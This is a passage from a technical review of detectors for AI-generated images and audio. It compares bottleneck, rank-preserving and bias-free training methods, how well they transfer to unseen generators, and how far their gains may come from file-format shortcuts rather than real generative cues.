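The router's choices fit the theory. For vocoder fakes, it made 59% of its selections from the two widest branches. For text-to-speech, it made 14% from those branches and 64% from the two narrowest. Cui and colleagues warn that this association doesn't establish that subtle artefacts cause the router to choose a wide branch.

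The detector uses these branches together with adversarial training, which alters the upper frequencies of the training recordings to make the detector fail. On fakes from commercial tools that were absent from the training data, the error fell from 1.19% to 0.91% with either the branches or adversarial training alone, and to 0.53% with both. On five outside benchmarks, a larger Whisper model averaged 2.18% error without the two components and 1.51% with them. The best of the 25 other systems averaged 3.36%, so Whisper and its training data already gave the detector a lead. This comparison is loose because the systems had different training data.

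Cui and colleagues trained only on English and Chinese, then tested the smaller Whisper model on five other languages.

| Language | Error without the two components | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7.11% | 5.65% |
| French | 5.17% | 3.92% |
| Japanese | 5.52% | 4.19% |
| Italian | 4.66% | 3.91% |
| Korean | 4.50% | 4.02% |

All five error rates fell but remain several times higher than those on English (1.01%) and Chinese (0.82%). The language test doesn't separate the effect of the branches from that of the adversarial training. Cui and colleagues report no error bars for any of these results, citing the cost of training.

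### The case against feature collapse

Other researchers think detectors already compress too much. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of NS-Net, argue this in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They trained an ordinary network on face swaps and found that it learned to recognise the fakes within a few iterations, when its loss on real images was still about 100 times its loss on fakes. Two principal components, the directions in which features vary most, captured almost all the variation in its features. They conclude that training reduces the features to a few patterns specific to the training fakes, so the detector misses other kinds of fakes.

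Their method, Effort, protects the features of a pretrained CLIP model during training. Singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ,

where the σ's are strengths in descending order and the u's and v's are perpendicular directions. Effort freezes the strongest parts and trains only the weakest. One added penalty keeps the directions perpendicular, and another keeps the overall size of the matrix constant. On two sets of unseen face swaps, ordinary fine-tuning had an average AUC of 0.859. Splitting the matrices raised it to 0.925, and the two penalties together raised it to 0.941.

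Yan and colleagues measure the effective rank of the features by the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of their variance. On faces, CLIP's rank was 160 before training, 159 after Effort and 57 after ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained detectors on ProGAN images and tested them on 19 sets of images, with these results:

| What training changes | Effective rank | Mean accuracy |
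|---|---|---|
| Only a final linear layer | 479 | 81.0% |
| The weakest part of each matrix (Effort) | 316 | 95.2% |
| A small update added to each matrix (LoRA) | 304 | 93.0% |
| All weights | 238 | 86.2% |

In the last three rows, a higher rank goes with higher accuracy, but the first row has the highest rank and the lowest accuracy. Yan and colleagues leave its accuracy out of their comparison of ranks and report it in a separate table, so the conflict is easy to miss. A high rank is evidently not enough for high accuracy. Untouched CLIP features may have many dimensions but represent the traces of generation too faintly for a linear layer to use.

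Effort may instead work because it prevents overfitting, with the high rank as a side effect, and this explanation fits the results at least as well. Effort did best when it trained one part of each matrix, with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.1% when it trained 256 parts. Training one part adjusts only about 190,000 numbers in a model of roughly 300 million, which limits how much the encoder can learn from the training fakes. This limit is also a form of compression, applied to the weights instead of the code. Achille and Soatto penalised the information in a network's weights, and the generalisation bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues includes a similar term.

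Yan and colleagues also object to discarding an image's subject, as VIB-Net and EIB-Net are designed to do. They argue that a detector should compare fake dogs with real dogs, so it has to recognize a dog. A uniform texture is normal in a painted wall but suspicious in a dog's coat. The subject can therefore be useful even if it doesn't indicate authenticity by itself.

In theory, a bottleneck can handle a texture cue whose meaning depends on the subject. The encoder can use the subject to compute a score, then leave the subject out of the code. But this requires enough computation before the code. A single linear layer on frozen features can't weight one feature differently depending on another, so dropping the subject at that point could make the texture cue much less useful.

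### Losses that reward more cues

Some methods based on information theory try to gather cues instead of removing them. In 2024, Ba, Liu and colleagues, in *Exposing the Deception*, presented a detector of face swaps in which four networks each extract a separate feature from the same face. To make the features complementary, they maximise the information that each one adds to the rest:

sum over i of I(zᵢ; Y | all features except zᵢ).

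In practice, training optimises a variational bound on this sum, which compares the predicted label probabilities with and without each feature. A second loss makes sure that merging the four features into one code doesn't lose information about the label.

The networks trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset, and Ba and colleagues then tested them on another, Celeb-DF.

| Losses added to cross-entropy | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
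|---|---|---|
| None | 0.966 | 0.816 |
| Complementary features | 0.977 | 0.827 |
| Merging without loss | 0.979 | 0.840 |
| Both | 0.983 | 0.864 |

The gain is larger on the unfamiliar dataset, as one would expect if the detector had found more cues, but the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. Performance on both datasets improved as the number of feature networks increased from three, but with seven networks it dropped significantly on Celeb-DF. Ba and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting from the extra parameters.

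The paper describes its merging step as an information bottleneck, but states that the removal of superfluous information "is not explicitly supervised". The loss contains no penalty on the rate, so the results don't measure the effect of compression.

The first loss also favors features that work only in combination over redundant ones. Suppose that JPEG marks and an upsampling pattern each identify every fake in the training set. A detector that records one cue in each of two features gets no reward, because neither feature adds information about the label once the other is known. The reward is highest when each feature is useless alone and only the pair reveals the label. An unseen generator may leave only one of the cues, so a detector would do better with redundant features. The measured gains suggest that training doesn't go as far as making each feature useless alone.

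### Rank and rate

Rank is the number of directions in which features vary, and rate is the number of bits they carry. A single number whose signal is 100 times as strong as its noise has a rank of 1 and can carry 6.6 bits. A code with 256 independent dimensions, each with a signal one tenth as strong as its noise, has a rank of 256 and can carry 1.8 bits. A detector's features could therefore have a high rank but a low rate.

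The two approaches conflict at the optimum for a two-class problem, where the minimal sufficient code is a single number, the ideal score. This is the kind of collapse that Yan and colleagues warn about. But every detector eventually reduces an image to one score, so the practical question is where this happens. InfoFD compresses after a frozen CLIP encoder, whose features keep their original rank. EIB-Net trains its whole encoder, so its features may collapse well before they reach the bottleneck.

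*Diversity over Uniformity*, a 2026 paper by several of the VIB-Net researchers, argues that trained detectors rely on a small set of very salient cues. It proposes a detector that both filters out irrelevant components and keeps the remaining features from collapsing.

Whether losing rank harms a detector depends on which dimensions it loses. A code that drops the direction the dog faces has one fewer dimension but predicts just as well. In the two-cue example, compression removes the generative cue first. Preserving the rank would have kept both cues, but a classifier trained on the same biased data would still rely more on the format trace.

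## Transfer to unseen generators and unseen image domains

Compression helps a detector in practice only if it removes more misleading cues than useful ones. The most direct test is to train a detector on a few generators and try it on others, or on pictures of other subjects. Researchers have run such tests on VIB-Net, EIB-Net and InfoFD, but the baselines vary so much in strength that the size of a gain often depends on which one is used.

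### VIB-Net, UnivFD and Effort

Zhang and colleagues tested their VIB-Net on images from 17 generators and report improvements over the best existing methods of 5.55% in mAP and 9.33% in accuracy. On unseen generators from a different family, such as diffusion models when the detector was trained on GAN fakes, the improvements were 12.48% and 23.59%. Accuracy rose almost twice as much as mAP in both comparisons. Since AP doesn't depend on a threshold, part of the accuracy gain probably came from scores that were better aligned with the 0.5 threshold.

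In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes five of the six VIB-Net researchers, tested VIB-Net again as a baseline for a newer detector, alongside UnivFD and Effort. In one experiment they trained every detector on about 20,000 photographs and images from two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN, and in the other they used GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQDM subsets. Both times they tested the detectors on images from the same 15 generators: six GANs, seven diffusion models, a face-swapping method and SAN, a network that enlarges photographs. Each table cell gives accuracy and then AP. The averages for the seven diffusion models and the six GANs are calculated from the published figures.

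| Training fakes | Test fakes | UnivFD | VIB-Net | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GANs | All 15 generators | 76.39% / 81.80% | 82.20% / 90.29% | 87.13% / 94.88% |
| Two GANs | Seven diffusion models | 64.2% / 68.9% | 74.0% / 84.4% | 85.4% / 93.6% |
| Two diffusion models | All 15 generators | 80.10% / 91.56% | 87.73% / 94.86% | 88.14% / 93.93% |
| Two diffusion models | Six GANs | 73.3% / 89.3% | 85.8% / 95.7% | 88.3% / 94.5% |

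The published average of 76.39% for UnivFD doesn't match its 15 individual accuracies, which average 75.1%. The other averages in the table are consistent.

VIB-Net beats UnivFD in every row. When the detectors are trained on GAN images, this advantage comes entirely from generators outside the GAN family. On the four GANs absent from training, the three detectors score similarly, with UnivFD at 92.2%, VIB-Net at 93.3% and Effort at 90.4%. Effort, which has no bottleneck and aims to keep more of CLIP's features, transfers much better from GANs to diffusion models.

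With diffusion training, VIB-Net has higher AP, while Effort's accuracy is 0.4 points higher. The accuracy difference means little, because the test sets may be small enough for chance alone to produce it. Every accuracy reported for VIB-Net is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with 200 test images per generator but also with rounding.

Where VIB-Net is least accurate depends on its training data. After GAN training, its accuracy was 58.5% on Midjourney, 68% on GLIDE and 69.5% on SAN. After diffusion training, it was 49.5% on face swaps, 71% on StarGAN and 73% on BigGAN. The low accuracy on StarGAN is mostly due to the threshold, since an AP of 96.7% means VIB-Net ranked most of the fakes above most of the photographs. The AP was only 71.1% on face swaps, compared with 79.2% for UnivFD, and 66.0% on Midjourney, so a better threshold would help little with either. Zhang and colleagues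 attribute the difficulty with face swaps to the uniform content of face-swap datasets, but a face swap also alters only part of a real picture, unlike any fake in the training data.

The comparison with UnivFD has a more serious weakness. The ablation in the same paper starts from a detector with CLIP features and an ordinary classifier, which is almost the same design as UnivFD. When trained on GAN-generated images, this baseline reached 82.17% accuracy and 88.40% AP. VIB-Net's accuracy was 82.20%, so the bottleneck added only 0.03 points of accuracy over the baseline, along with about two points of AP. The classifier's size or the training settings may explain why the baseline and UnivFD differ by six points despite their similar designs, and these factors could also explain VIB-Net's lead over UnivFD.

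A better threshold alone can also produce a gain of this size. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes a way to recalibrate a trained detector. Recalibration raised UnivFD's average accuracy over 16 generators from 78.4% to 86.4%, or to 86.2% without using labels. That is a larger improvement than VIB-Net's over UnivFD in the GAN-trained experiment.

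### An independent retest

Li and colleagues, who did not help develop any of the three detectors, retrained them all on the same data. The real images were photographs from the COCO dataset. The fakes were the same photographs passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and each kept the subject and dimensions of its original. This should suit VIB-Net, because subject matter is a true nuisance in such data and the invariance theorem applies to it.

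They tested on three groups of images. AIGCDetect covers 16 older generators, and AIGIBench contains 25 sets that include face swaps and recent text-to-image models. The third group consists of Chameleon, SynthWildX and WildRF, whose images have circulated online. Each cell again gives accuracy, then AP.

| Test images | UnivFD | VIB-Net | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetect | 88.0% / 94.8% | 85.3% / 95.3% | 89.9% / 95.9% |
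| AIGIBench | 64.4% / 74.6% | 65.8% / 78.4% | 76.8% / 82.4% |
| Online images | 56.1% / 58.6% | 58.6% / 66.0% | 55.7% / 62.5% |

On AIGCDetect, VIB-Net is less accurate than UnivFD, and its AP is only half a point higher. Its advantage in AP grows to 3.8 points on AIGIBench and 7.4 on the online images. The advantage is larger on six recent text-to-image models in AIGIBench (FLUX.1, Midjourney 6, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL), where VIB-Net's AP averages 82.8%, compared with 68.6% for UnivFD and 93.2% for Effort. Its accuracy on these models averages only 63.9%, so most of the improvement in ranking does not translate into correct classifications at the standard threshold.

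This comparison is the best evidence that VIB-Net improves on a linear layer, because an outside group trained both detectors on pairs with matching subjects. It doesn't isolate the effect of the rate penalty from that of VIB-Net's other additions, and the results have no error bars.

All three detectors are nearly useless on the online images. On Chameleon, VIB-Net got 60.8% accuracy and Effort 57.0%, while labelling every image authentic would give 57.1%. But *Adaptive Forensic Feature Refinement via Intrinsic Importance Perception* (Yang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.1% for Effort on Chameleon after training on ProGAN and 89.4% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Effort's design was the same in both papers, so the gap of about 30 points must come from the training data and procedure. VIB-Net might also do much better on Chameleon with other training data, but Yang and colleagues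 didn't test it.

The pretrained encoder can matter as much as the training data. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on DINOv3 features averaged 94.0% over four collections of online images, including Chameleon and WildRF. With features from the older DINOv2, the average was 30.4 points lower. The paper attributes the difference to newer encoders' pretraining data, which included similar material. No bottleneck in the literature has produced a gain nearly as large.

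### EIB-Net on new generators

Zhang and colleagues trained their detector, EIB-Net, on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested it on all eight GenImage generators. They describe its 83.51% as the best average accuracy "across unseen generators", but that average includes the training generator. It also includes Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, whose images are so similar to the training images that an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same training classifies 99.8% and 98.7% of them correctly.

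Leaving out those easy cases changes the ranking. PatchCraft, an earlier detector based on fine texture, averages 82.30% over all eight generators in the same comparison, slightly below EIB-Net. Without the training generator, PatchCraft averages 81.3% and EIB-Net 81.2%. The results below are for the five generators outside the Stable Diffusion family.

| Test generator | ResNet-50 | PatchCraft | EIB-Net |
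|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 61.25% | 79.00% | 76.92% |
| ADM | 57.83% | 77.30% | 72.17% |
| GLIDE | 69.58% | 78.40% | 80.25% |
| VQDM | 59.67% | 83.70% | 64.25% |
| BigGAN | 53.75% | 72.40% | 74.83% |
| Average of the five | 60.4% | 78.2% | 73.7% |

EIB-Net performs far better than the ResNet-50 it is built on. PatchCraft transfers better than EIB-Net, mainly because of its results on VQDM, but it is less accurate on the Stable Diffusion family, at about 89% compared with almost 100% for EIB-Net. EIB-Net's close fit to its training generator therefore raises its average over the eight generators.

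The bottleneck adds 2.89 points to EIB-Net's average over the eight generators. If choosing the smoothest patch already gives nearly perfect results on the Stable Diffusion family, the whole gain comes from the other five generators, where it would average about 4.6 points. That would be a useful improvement, though it is based on single runs.

### From bedrooms to ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether EIB-Net transfers to new subject matter. They trained it on 20%, 5% or 1% of the DiffusionForensics dataset, which has 80,000 photographs of bedrooms and 80,000 bedroom images generated by ADM, a diffusion model. The test images covered the much broader range of subjects in ImageNet, with fakes from ADM or an early version of Stable Diffusion. The ADM test comes closer to isolating the change of content, because the Stable Diffusion test also changes the generator.

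| Training data used | Test generator | ResNet-50 | Best of four baselines | EIB-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ADM | 64.73% | 74.54% | 86.70% |
| 5% | ADM | 71.29% | 81.20% | 87.50% |
| 1% | ADM | 70.90% | 72.29% | 85.80% |
| 20% | Stable Diffusion | 46.18% | 56.55% | 87.47% |
| 5% | Stable Diffusion | 43.27% | 57.67% | 87.87% |
| 1% | Stable Diffusion | 39.98% | 53.91% | 81.93% |

On held-out bedroom images, ResNet-50 was 100% accurate with 20% of the data and 99.45% accurate with 5%. Its accuracy collapses on ImageNet, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to the bedroom images. EIB-Net loses only about 13 points and performs almost equally well on both test generators.

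Zhang and colleagues credit both patch selection and the bottleneck for this result, but they report no run with patch selection alone on this dataset. Patch selection may well account for most of the result, as it did on GenImage. A smooth patch of a bedroom wall resembles a smooth patch of sky far more than a bedroom resembles a landscape, so the change of subject is much smaller for a detector that sees only the patch.

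ResNet-50's accuracy of 40% to 46% on Stable Diffusion is below chance for a balanced test. Either the test set contains more fakes than photographs, or the model learned a cue from the bedroom images, possibly file format or image size, that indicates the wrong class on ImageNet.

### InfoFD on GenImage and CO-SPY

InfoFD reports much higher numbers. Qin and colleagues trained it on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and it averaged 97.82% over the eight generators. They retrained six baselines on the same images, including UnivFD, which averaged 71.92%. For three others, FatFormer, AIDE and C2P-CLIP, they used the developers' published weights. FatFormer and C2P-CLIP scored 97% and 98% on BigGAN but only 68% and 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which suggests that their developers had trained them on GAN images. Their averages of 77% and 82% are therefore weak evidence of how InfoFD's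 design compares with theirs.

Yang and colleagues used the same training and test generators for a different set of detectors. Neither Effort nor ForgeLens, which adds small trainable modules to CLIP, has an information bottleneck.

| Detector | Results from | All eight generators | Five outside the Stable Diffusion family |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | Qin and colleagues | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| UnivFD | Yang and colleagues | 73.9% | 68.8% |
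| Effort | Yang and colleagues | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| ForgeLens | Yang and colleagues | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| InfoFD | Qin and colleagues | 97.8% | 97.3% |

Two entries correct apparent errors in the papers. The published average for Effort is 91.10%, but its eight accuracies average 90.1%. InfoFD's main results list 94.79% for VQDM, but the separate accuracies for photographs and fakes in the appendix imply 98.79%, and only 98.79% fits the published average.

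Unlike EIB-Net, InfoFD keeps its accuracy outside the Stable Diffusion family. The bottleneck may not be the reason, because InfoFD also uses features from halfway through CLIP's encoder. Yang and colleagues' detector, I2P, learns which layer of CLIP is most useful. With CLIP frozen and a classifier on the chosen intermediate layer, I2P reached 96.87% on GenImage after training on only 1,600 images. That is within a percentage point of InfoFD, although I2P has no bottleneck. A version using CLIP's final layer reached 89.41%.

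In InfoFD's own ablation, the version with neither noise nor a target reached only 91.57%, even though it read the same halfway layer, so the rest of the method did help in that setup. But this baseline is weak, because other researchers could improve it by five points with a different training procedure. UnivFD is also a weak baseline, since it scored 72% and 74% in the two comparisons, while a final-layer detector with a nearly identical design got 89.41%.

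On CO-SPY, a newer benchmark with 22 generators, InfoFD averaged 98.92% after the same training. The next best detector, AIDE, averaged 81.32% with its published weights, and the best retrained baseline, FreqNet, averaged 74.60%. InfoFD's lowest score was 93.21%, on a fast version of FLUX.1. It scored between 97.5% and 99.5% on the other generators, including SDXL, where FreqNet scored 43%.

CO-SPY's public release contains only fakes, so Qin and colleagues took real photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of JPEGs, and drew a new random sample for each generator. Any consistent difference between the MSCOCO photographs and CO-SPY's fakes, in compression, size or subject, could help the detector on all 22 tests. The results of Yang and colleagues on five of the same generators give some reason to suspect this. None of their four detectors exceeded 86% on Stable Diffusion 3, where InfoFD got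 99.3%. InfoFD may be better at detecting this generator's images, but the photographs in the two tests may also differ.

A third experiment, in InfoFD's appendix, trained the detector on a different dataset, the ProGAN images of Wang and colleagues, and tested it on 16 generators. InfoFD reached 86.35% accuracy and 96.06% AP, compared with 74.25% and 87.13% for UnivFD, and 87.75% and 96.72% for a detector also named CO-SPY, which combines semantic and pixel features. The 12-point lead in accuracy over UnivFD is again partly due to the choice of threshold, since recalibrated UnivFD reached the same 86.35% on what appears to be the same set of generators. The nine-point lead in AP is stronger evidence because AP does not depend on a threshold. InfoFD's accuracy was lowest on WFIR, a set of faces, at 58.17%, although its AP there was 96.56%. Qin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to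 the large difference between faces and the training images.

### Could format traces explain the gains?

Because every subset of GenImage has the same format bias, a detector that learned only the file format would transfer perfectly from one GenImage generator to all the others. EIB-Net, InfoFD and the diffusion-trained VIB-Net were all trained on GenImage, and their papers mention no step that gives photographs and fakes the same compression.

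EIB-Net can't be relying on format alone, since it misses about a third of the VQDM test images even though those fakes are PNGs like the rest. InfoFD's scores are more ambiguous, because either a general generative cue or a format trace would produce its high, nearly equal accuracy on eight very different generators. Its results after ProGAN training point towards a generative cue but aren't conclusive, because the photographs in that training set come from LSUN, which also consists of JPEGs.

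The most useful test is in InfoFD's appendix, where Qin and colleagues applied JPEG compression or blur to all of GenImage's test images, real and generated. They tested the usual version of InfoFD, which uses the output of CLIP's twelfth block, and a version that uses the output of the final block. A larger blur value means a stronger blur.

| Processing of test images | Twelfth block, accuracy | Twelfth block, AP | Final block, accuracy | Final block, AP |
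|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.8% | not reported | not reported |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 92.6% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 75.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 60.5% | 90.4% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 58.2% | 88.6% | 69.0% | 77.1% |
| Blur 1 | 58.2% | 76.4% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| Blur 2 | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Blur 3 | 57.8% | 62.4% | 52.6% | 62.0% |

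JPEG compression at quality 95 is almost invisible, and it changes GenImage's photographs little because most are already JPEGs at quality 96. However, it gives the fakes their first JPEG traces. InfoFD's AP drops by six points at quality 95 and no further at quality 90. If compression were gradually removing a generative cue, AP should keep dropping as the quality falls. A sudden drop followed by a plateau looks more like the removal of a format difference, although a very fragile generative cue could produce the same pattern.

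InfoFD still reaches an AP of about 94% after this step, so it ranks most fakes above most photographs even when both are JPEGs. But the test doesn't remove every format difference, because the photographs have gone through JPEG compression twice and the fakes only once, and double compression leaves its own traces.

At quality 80, InfoFD's AP is still 90%, but its accuracy is only 60.5%, so it must have misclassified most images of one class. By the reasoning behind BIAS-ID, such a one-sided shift in its predictions suggests that the detector uses compression as evidence, though a sink class could also cause it. Separate accuracies for photographs and fakes would show which class InfoFD gets wrong, but the appendix gives these only for unprocessed images.

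BIAS-ID found that AIDE treats compression as a sign that an image is real, and InfoFD's tests show the same pattern. Compression at quality 95 lowers AIDE's accuracy from 86.9% to 59.4%, while its AP is still 85.7%.

Qin and colleagues attribute InfoFD's fragility to its use of an intermediate layer, since deeper layers tend to withstand disturbances better. The final block does lose accuracy more slowly, and below quality 95 it is more accurate than the intermediate layer. Intermediate layers keep more of an image's fine detail, including traces of both generation and compression. Either kind of trace could explain why intermediate layers do better on GenImage for InfoFD and I2P.

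The blur test is less useful for judging the role of format, because blur erases both kinds of trace. Even the mildest blur reduces InfoFD's AP to 76%, so whatever cue the detector uses is mostly fine detail.

Other post-processing tests add little. In their diffusion-trained experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression (qualities 90, 80 and 70) and blur (three strengths) to the test images. They found that most existing detectors got significantly worse as the processing became stronger, but either a format bias or lost evidence could cause this. The EIB-Net paper reports no compression, blur or resizing tests. *GlobalForge* offers no evidence about a rate penalty, because its loss doesn't contain one, and its resizing test was on UnivFD.

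### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a bottleneck detector with an otherwise identical detector that lacks the rate penalty, training both on photographs and fakes with the same compression history. The retest by Li and colleagues comes closest because its photographs and fakes match in subject and size, but they don't say how they saved the autoencoder's output. If they saved it without compression, the photographs still carried JPEG traces that the fakes had at least partly lost. Even a perfect match would have left the effect of the penalty unclear, because they trained VIB-Net at only one setting.

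To run the experiment, a researcher would train one architecture, such as VIB-Net or EIB-Net, with β at 0 and at several larger values, keeping the added layers the same throughout. The researcher would use training images of equal size and make compression agree with the label in 50%, 80%, 95% or 100% of them. At 50%, compression would be a nuisance variable, and at 100% it would reproduce the flaw in GenImage.

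The test should use fakes from unseen generators and cover all four combinations of compressed and uncompressed photographs and fakes. Running several random seeds would separate a real gain from luck, and reporting AUC next to accuracy would separate it from a shifted threshold. Trying to recover the JPEG quality from the bottleneck's code would directly check whether the code still contains compression information.

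This experiment could refute a prediction of the two-cue calculation. When compression agrees with the label half the time, a larger β should make the detector less sensitive to format. When it agrees 95% of the time and the generative cue is less reliable than that, a larger β should make the detector *more* dependent on format, until the penalty is so strong that the code holds no information. If the penalty instead reduced the dependence on format in both cases, bottlenecks would have a useful effect that the theory doesn't explain.

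Qin and colleagues extracted the CLIP features in advance and trained InfoFD on a single consumer graphics card, so most research groups could probably train it dozens of times with different values of β.

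## Other ways to remove shortcuts

A bottleneck's loss contains no information about which features are shortcuts. Most other methods supply that information by changing the training images, the features or the final score.

### Making each fake from a photograph

If every fake has the same subject, size and file history as a photograph in the training set, those properties no longer predict the label. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini et al., 2024) describes such a dataset, built for B-Free, the detector that was most stable under JPEG compression in the BIAS-ID tests. The team took 51,517 photographs from COCO and passed each through the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally redraws a masked part of an image. With an empty mask, it regenerates the whole image but keeps its content. Unlike a pass through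 the autoencoder alone, this process includes the denoising steps and leaves traces at both low and high frequencies.

They also made fakes in which the model replaced one object with another from the same category or a different one. They then made a second version of each of these three images, with the photograph's original background pixels restored. This gives six fakes per photograph and 309,102 in total. Training samples real and fake images equally. The detector is a DINOv2 encoder, and they fine-tuned all of it on large crops without resizing.

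Guillaro and colleagues compared several ways of making the fakes. These are averages over ten test sets:

| Training fakes | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated with an empty mask | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, plus objects replaced within their category | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| All six kinds, plus noise, scaling and other alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

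Matching the content raised accuracy by about 19 points but AUC by only 0.011. The caption-trained detector already ranked most images correctly, so matching mainly moved its scores to the correct side of the threshold, while replacing objects improved the ranking.

Training on the B-Free dataset also helped another detector, RINE, which uses features from several layers of CLIP. Its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 65.0% after training on ProGAN images. However, a linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features reached only 68.5%, compared with 95.2% when the whole encoder was fine-tuned on the same data. Clean data help little if the frozen features barely represent the cues that generators leave.

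B-Free's full evaluation covers 27 generators and 15 published detectors. DMID, a ResNet-50 trained on latent diffusion images, was the best of the 15 on every group of images.

| Test images | UnivFD | DMID | B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten test sets above | 62.4% | 75.6% | 96.3% |
| GenImage, with fakes compressed like the photographs | 65.5% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| FakeInversion, with photographs chosen to resemble the fakes | 52.8% | 96.1% | 86.2% |
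| SynthWildX, collected from the social network X | 52.5% | 76.6% | 95.6% |

Guillaro and colleagues expect their detector to fail on future generators that work completely differently. When Xu and colleagues retested it on eight sets of images from the latest generators, its average AUC was 0.67. It also still had some format bias, since swapping the formats of real and generated images changed its AUC by 0.076 on average.

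### Bias towards the reconstruction method

When the two classes match in everything else, only the traces of the reconstruction separate them. A detector can then depend too heavily on that one kind of trace. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this artefact bias in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. It is mostly a problem of coverage, because the traces do come from a generative model but are only one kind. Part of it may also be a shortcut, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a reconstruction starts by encoding a photograph, whereas ordinary generation only denoises and decodes. Any marks left by the encoding step would predict the label in training but not in use.

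The artefact-bias researchers made two sets of fakes from the same COCO photographs. They made one set by passing the photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the other by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again with SRGAN, a GAN that fills in missing detail. A detector trained on the autoencoder fakes was better at detecting images from diffusion models, and one trained on the SRGAN fakes was better at detecting images from GANs. Training one detector on both sets did not consistently combine these strengths.

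They blame conflicting gradients. Let g_v and g_s be the gradients from the autoencoder and SRGAN fakes, λ the share of autoencoder fakes and η the learning rate. One training step changes the loss on the autoencoder fakes by approximately

−η(λ‖g_v‖² + (1 − λ) g_v·g_s).

If the gradients point in opposing directions, g_v·g_s is negative, and training on the SRGAN fakes slows or reverses progress on the autoencoder fakes. But the cosine similarity between the gradients averaged 0.015 over 50 batches and was negative in 14 of them. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would also have a cosine near zero, so the two tasks look more independent than opposed.

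Their remedy, ACEF, trains one detector on each set, freezes both, and trains a small network to combine their intermediate features, with weights that depend on the image. The figures below compare ACEF with DDA, which uses only autoencoder reconstructions and gives each one the same JPEG quality as its original. They are average accuracies on nine GANs and nine diffusion models.

| Encoder | Method | GANs | Diffusion models |
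|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DDA | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2 | ACEF | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DINOv3 | DDA | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| DINOv3 | ACEF | 94.1% | 95.1% |

Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 raised DDA's accuracy on GANs by 16.7 points, almost as much as ACEF did. Artefact bias therefore depends on the encoder as well as the training data.

### More generators

Another way to broaden coverage is to collect fakes from many generators. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding generators first improves detection and then worsens it, a pattern the paper calls "benefit then conflict".

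They combined 8,000 photographs with 8,000 fakes from one, two, four or eight GenImage generators. Another set had about 9,000 fakes from several thousand generators. As the number of generators rose, the spread of the fakes' features increased, while that of the photographs' features hardly changed. They attribute the increase to the spread between the generators' averages, which grows as the generators become more diverse and adds to the average spread within each generator. The two classes also became harder to separate, especially with a frozen CLIP encoder.

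This experiment shows that a more varied task is harder, but it does not show that variety harms transfer to unseen generators. The number of images per generator also fell from 8,000 to about two, which could explain part of the decline.

Better evidence comes from retraining published detectors on fakes from about 4,700 generators, which shows that diversity hurts some designs but not others. Averaged over four benchmarks, UnivFD's accuracy was 77.3% after training on ProGAN alone and 59.8% after training on the large collection. The paper concludes that existing detectors do worse at this scale than with a single source, but in its own results AIDE's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.2%. Swin-T, an ordinary vision model, reached 89.7% with the large collection.

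The proposed remedy, GAPL, describes every image in terms of 64 prototypes. A small network first learns from photographs and from images by ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, and the main directions of variation in its features become the prototypes. GAPL then fine-tunes CLIP on the large collection and replaces each image's features with a weighted average of the transformed prototypes. This limits how far the features can spread, but because GAPL adds no noise to the averaging weights, it doesn't limit how many bits the features carry.

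GAPL reached 95.5% accuracy on the four benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for fine-tuning without prototypes. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose only from 97.9% to 99.0%, so much of the accuracy gain probably came from scores that fit the decision threshold better.

Training on more generators did not prevent format bias in GAPL. In Xu and colleagues' swap test, its AUC changed by 0.264 on average and was 0.457 in the worst combination of formats. Adding a generator does not help against a format shortcut if its images differ from the photographs in the same accidental way as the other fakes.

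### Hiding which generator made an image

In their paper on asymmetric bias learning, Zhang and colleagues try to remove generator-specific features from inside the detector. Their method, MAFL, adds a second network that tries to identify the generator of each training fake from the detector's features. Training alternates between improving this second network and changing the features so that it fails. The loss for the features is

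adversarial loss = L_entropy + 0.5 L_alignment + 0.3 L_reversal.

The entropy term is lowest when the second network gives every generator the same probability. The alignment term pulls the features of all fakes together, and the reversal term rewards probability on the wrong generators. With only two training generators, the reversal term works partly against the entropy term, because if the network always picks the wrong generator, its output still identifies the right one.

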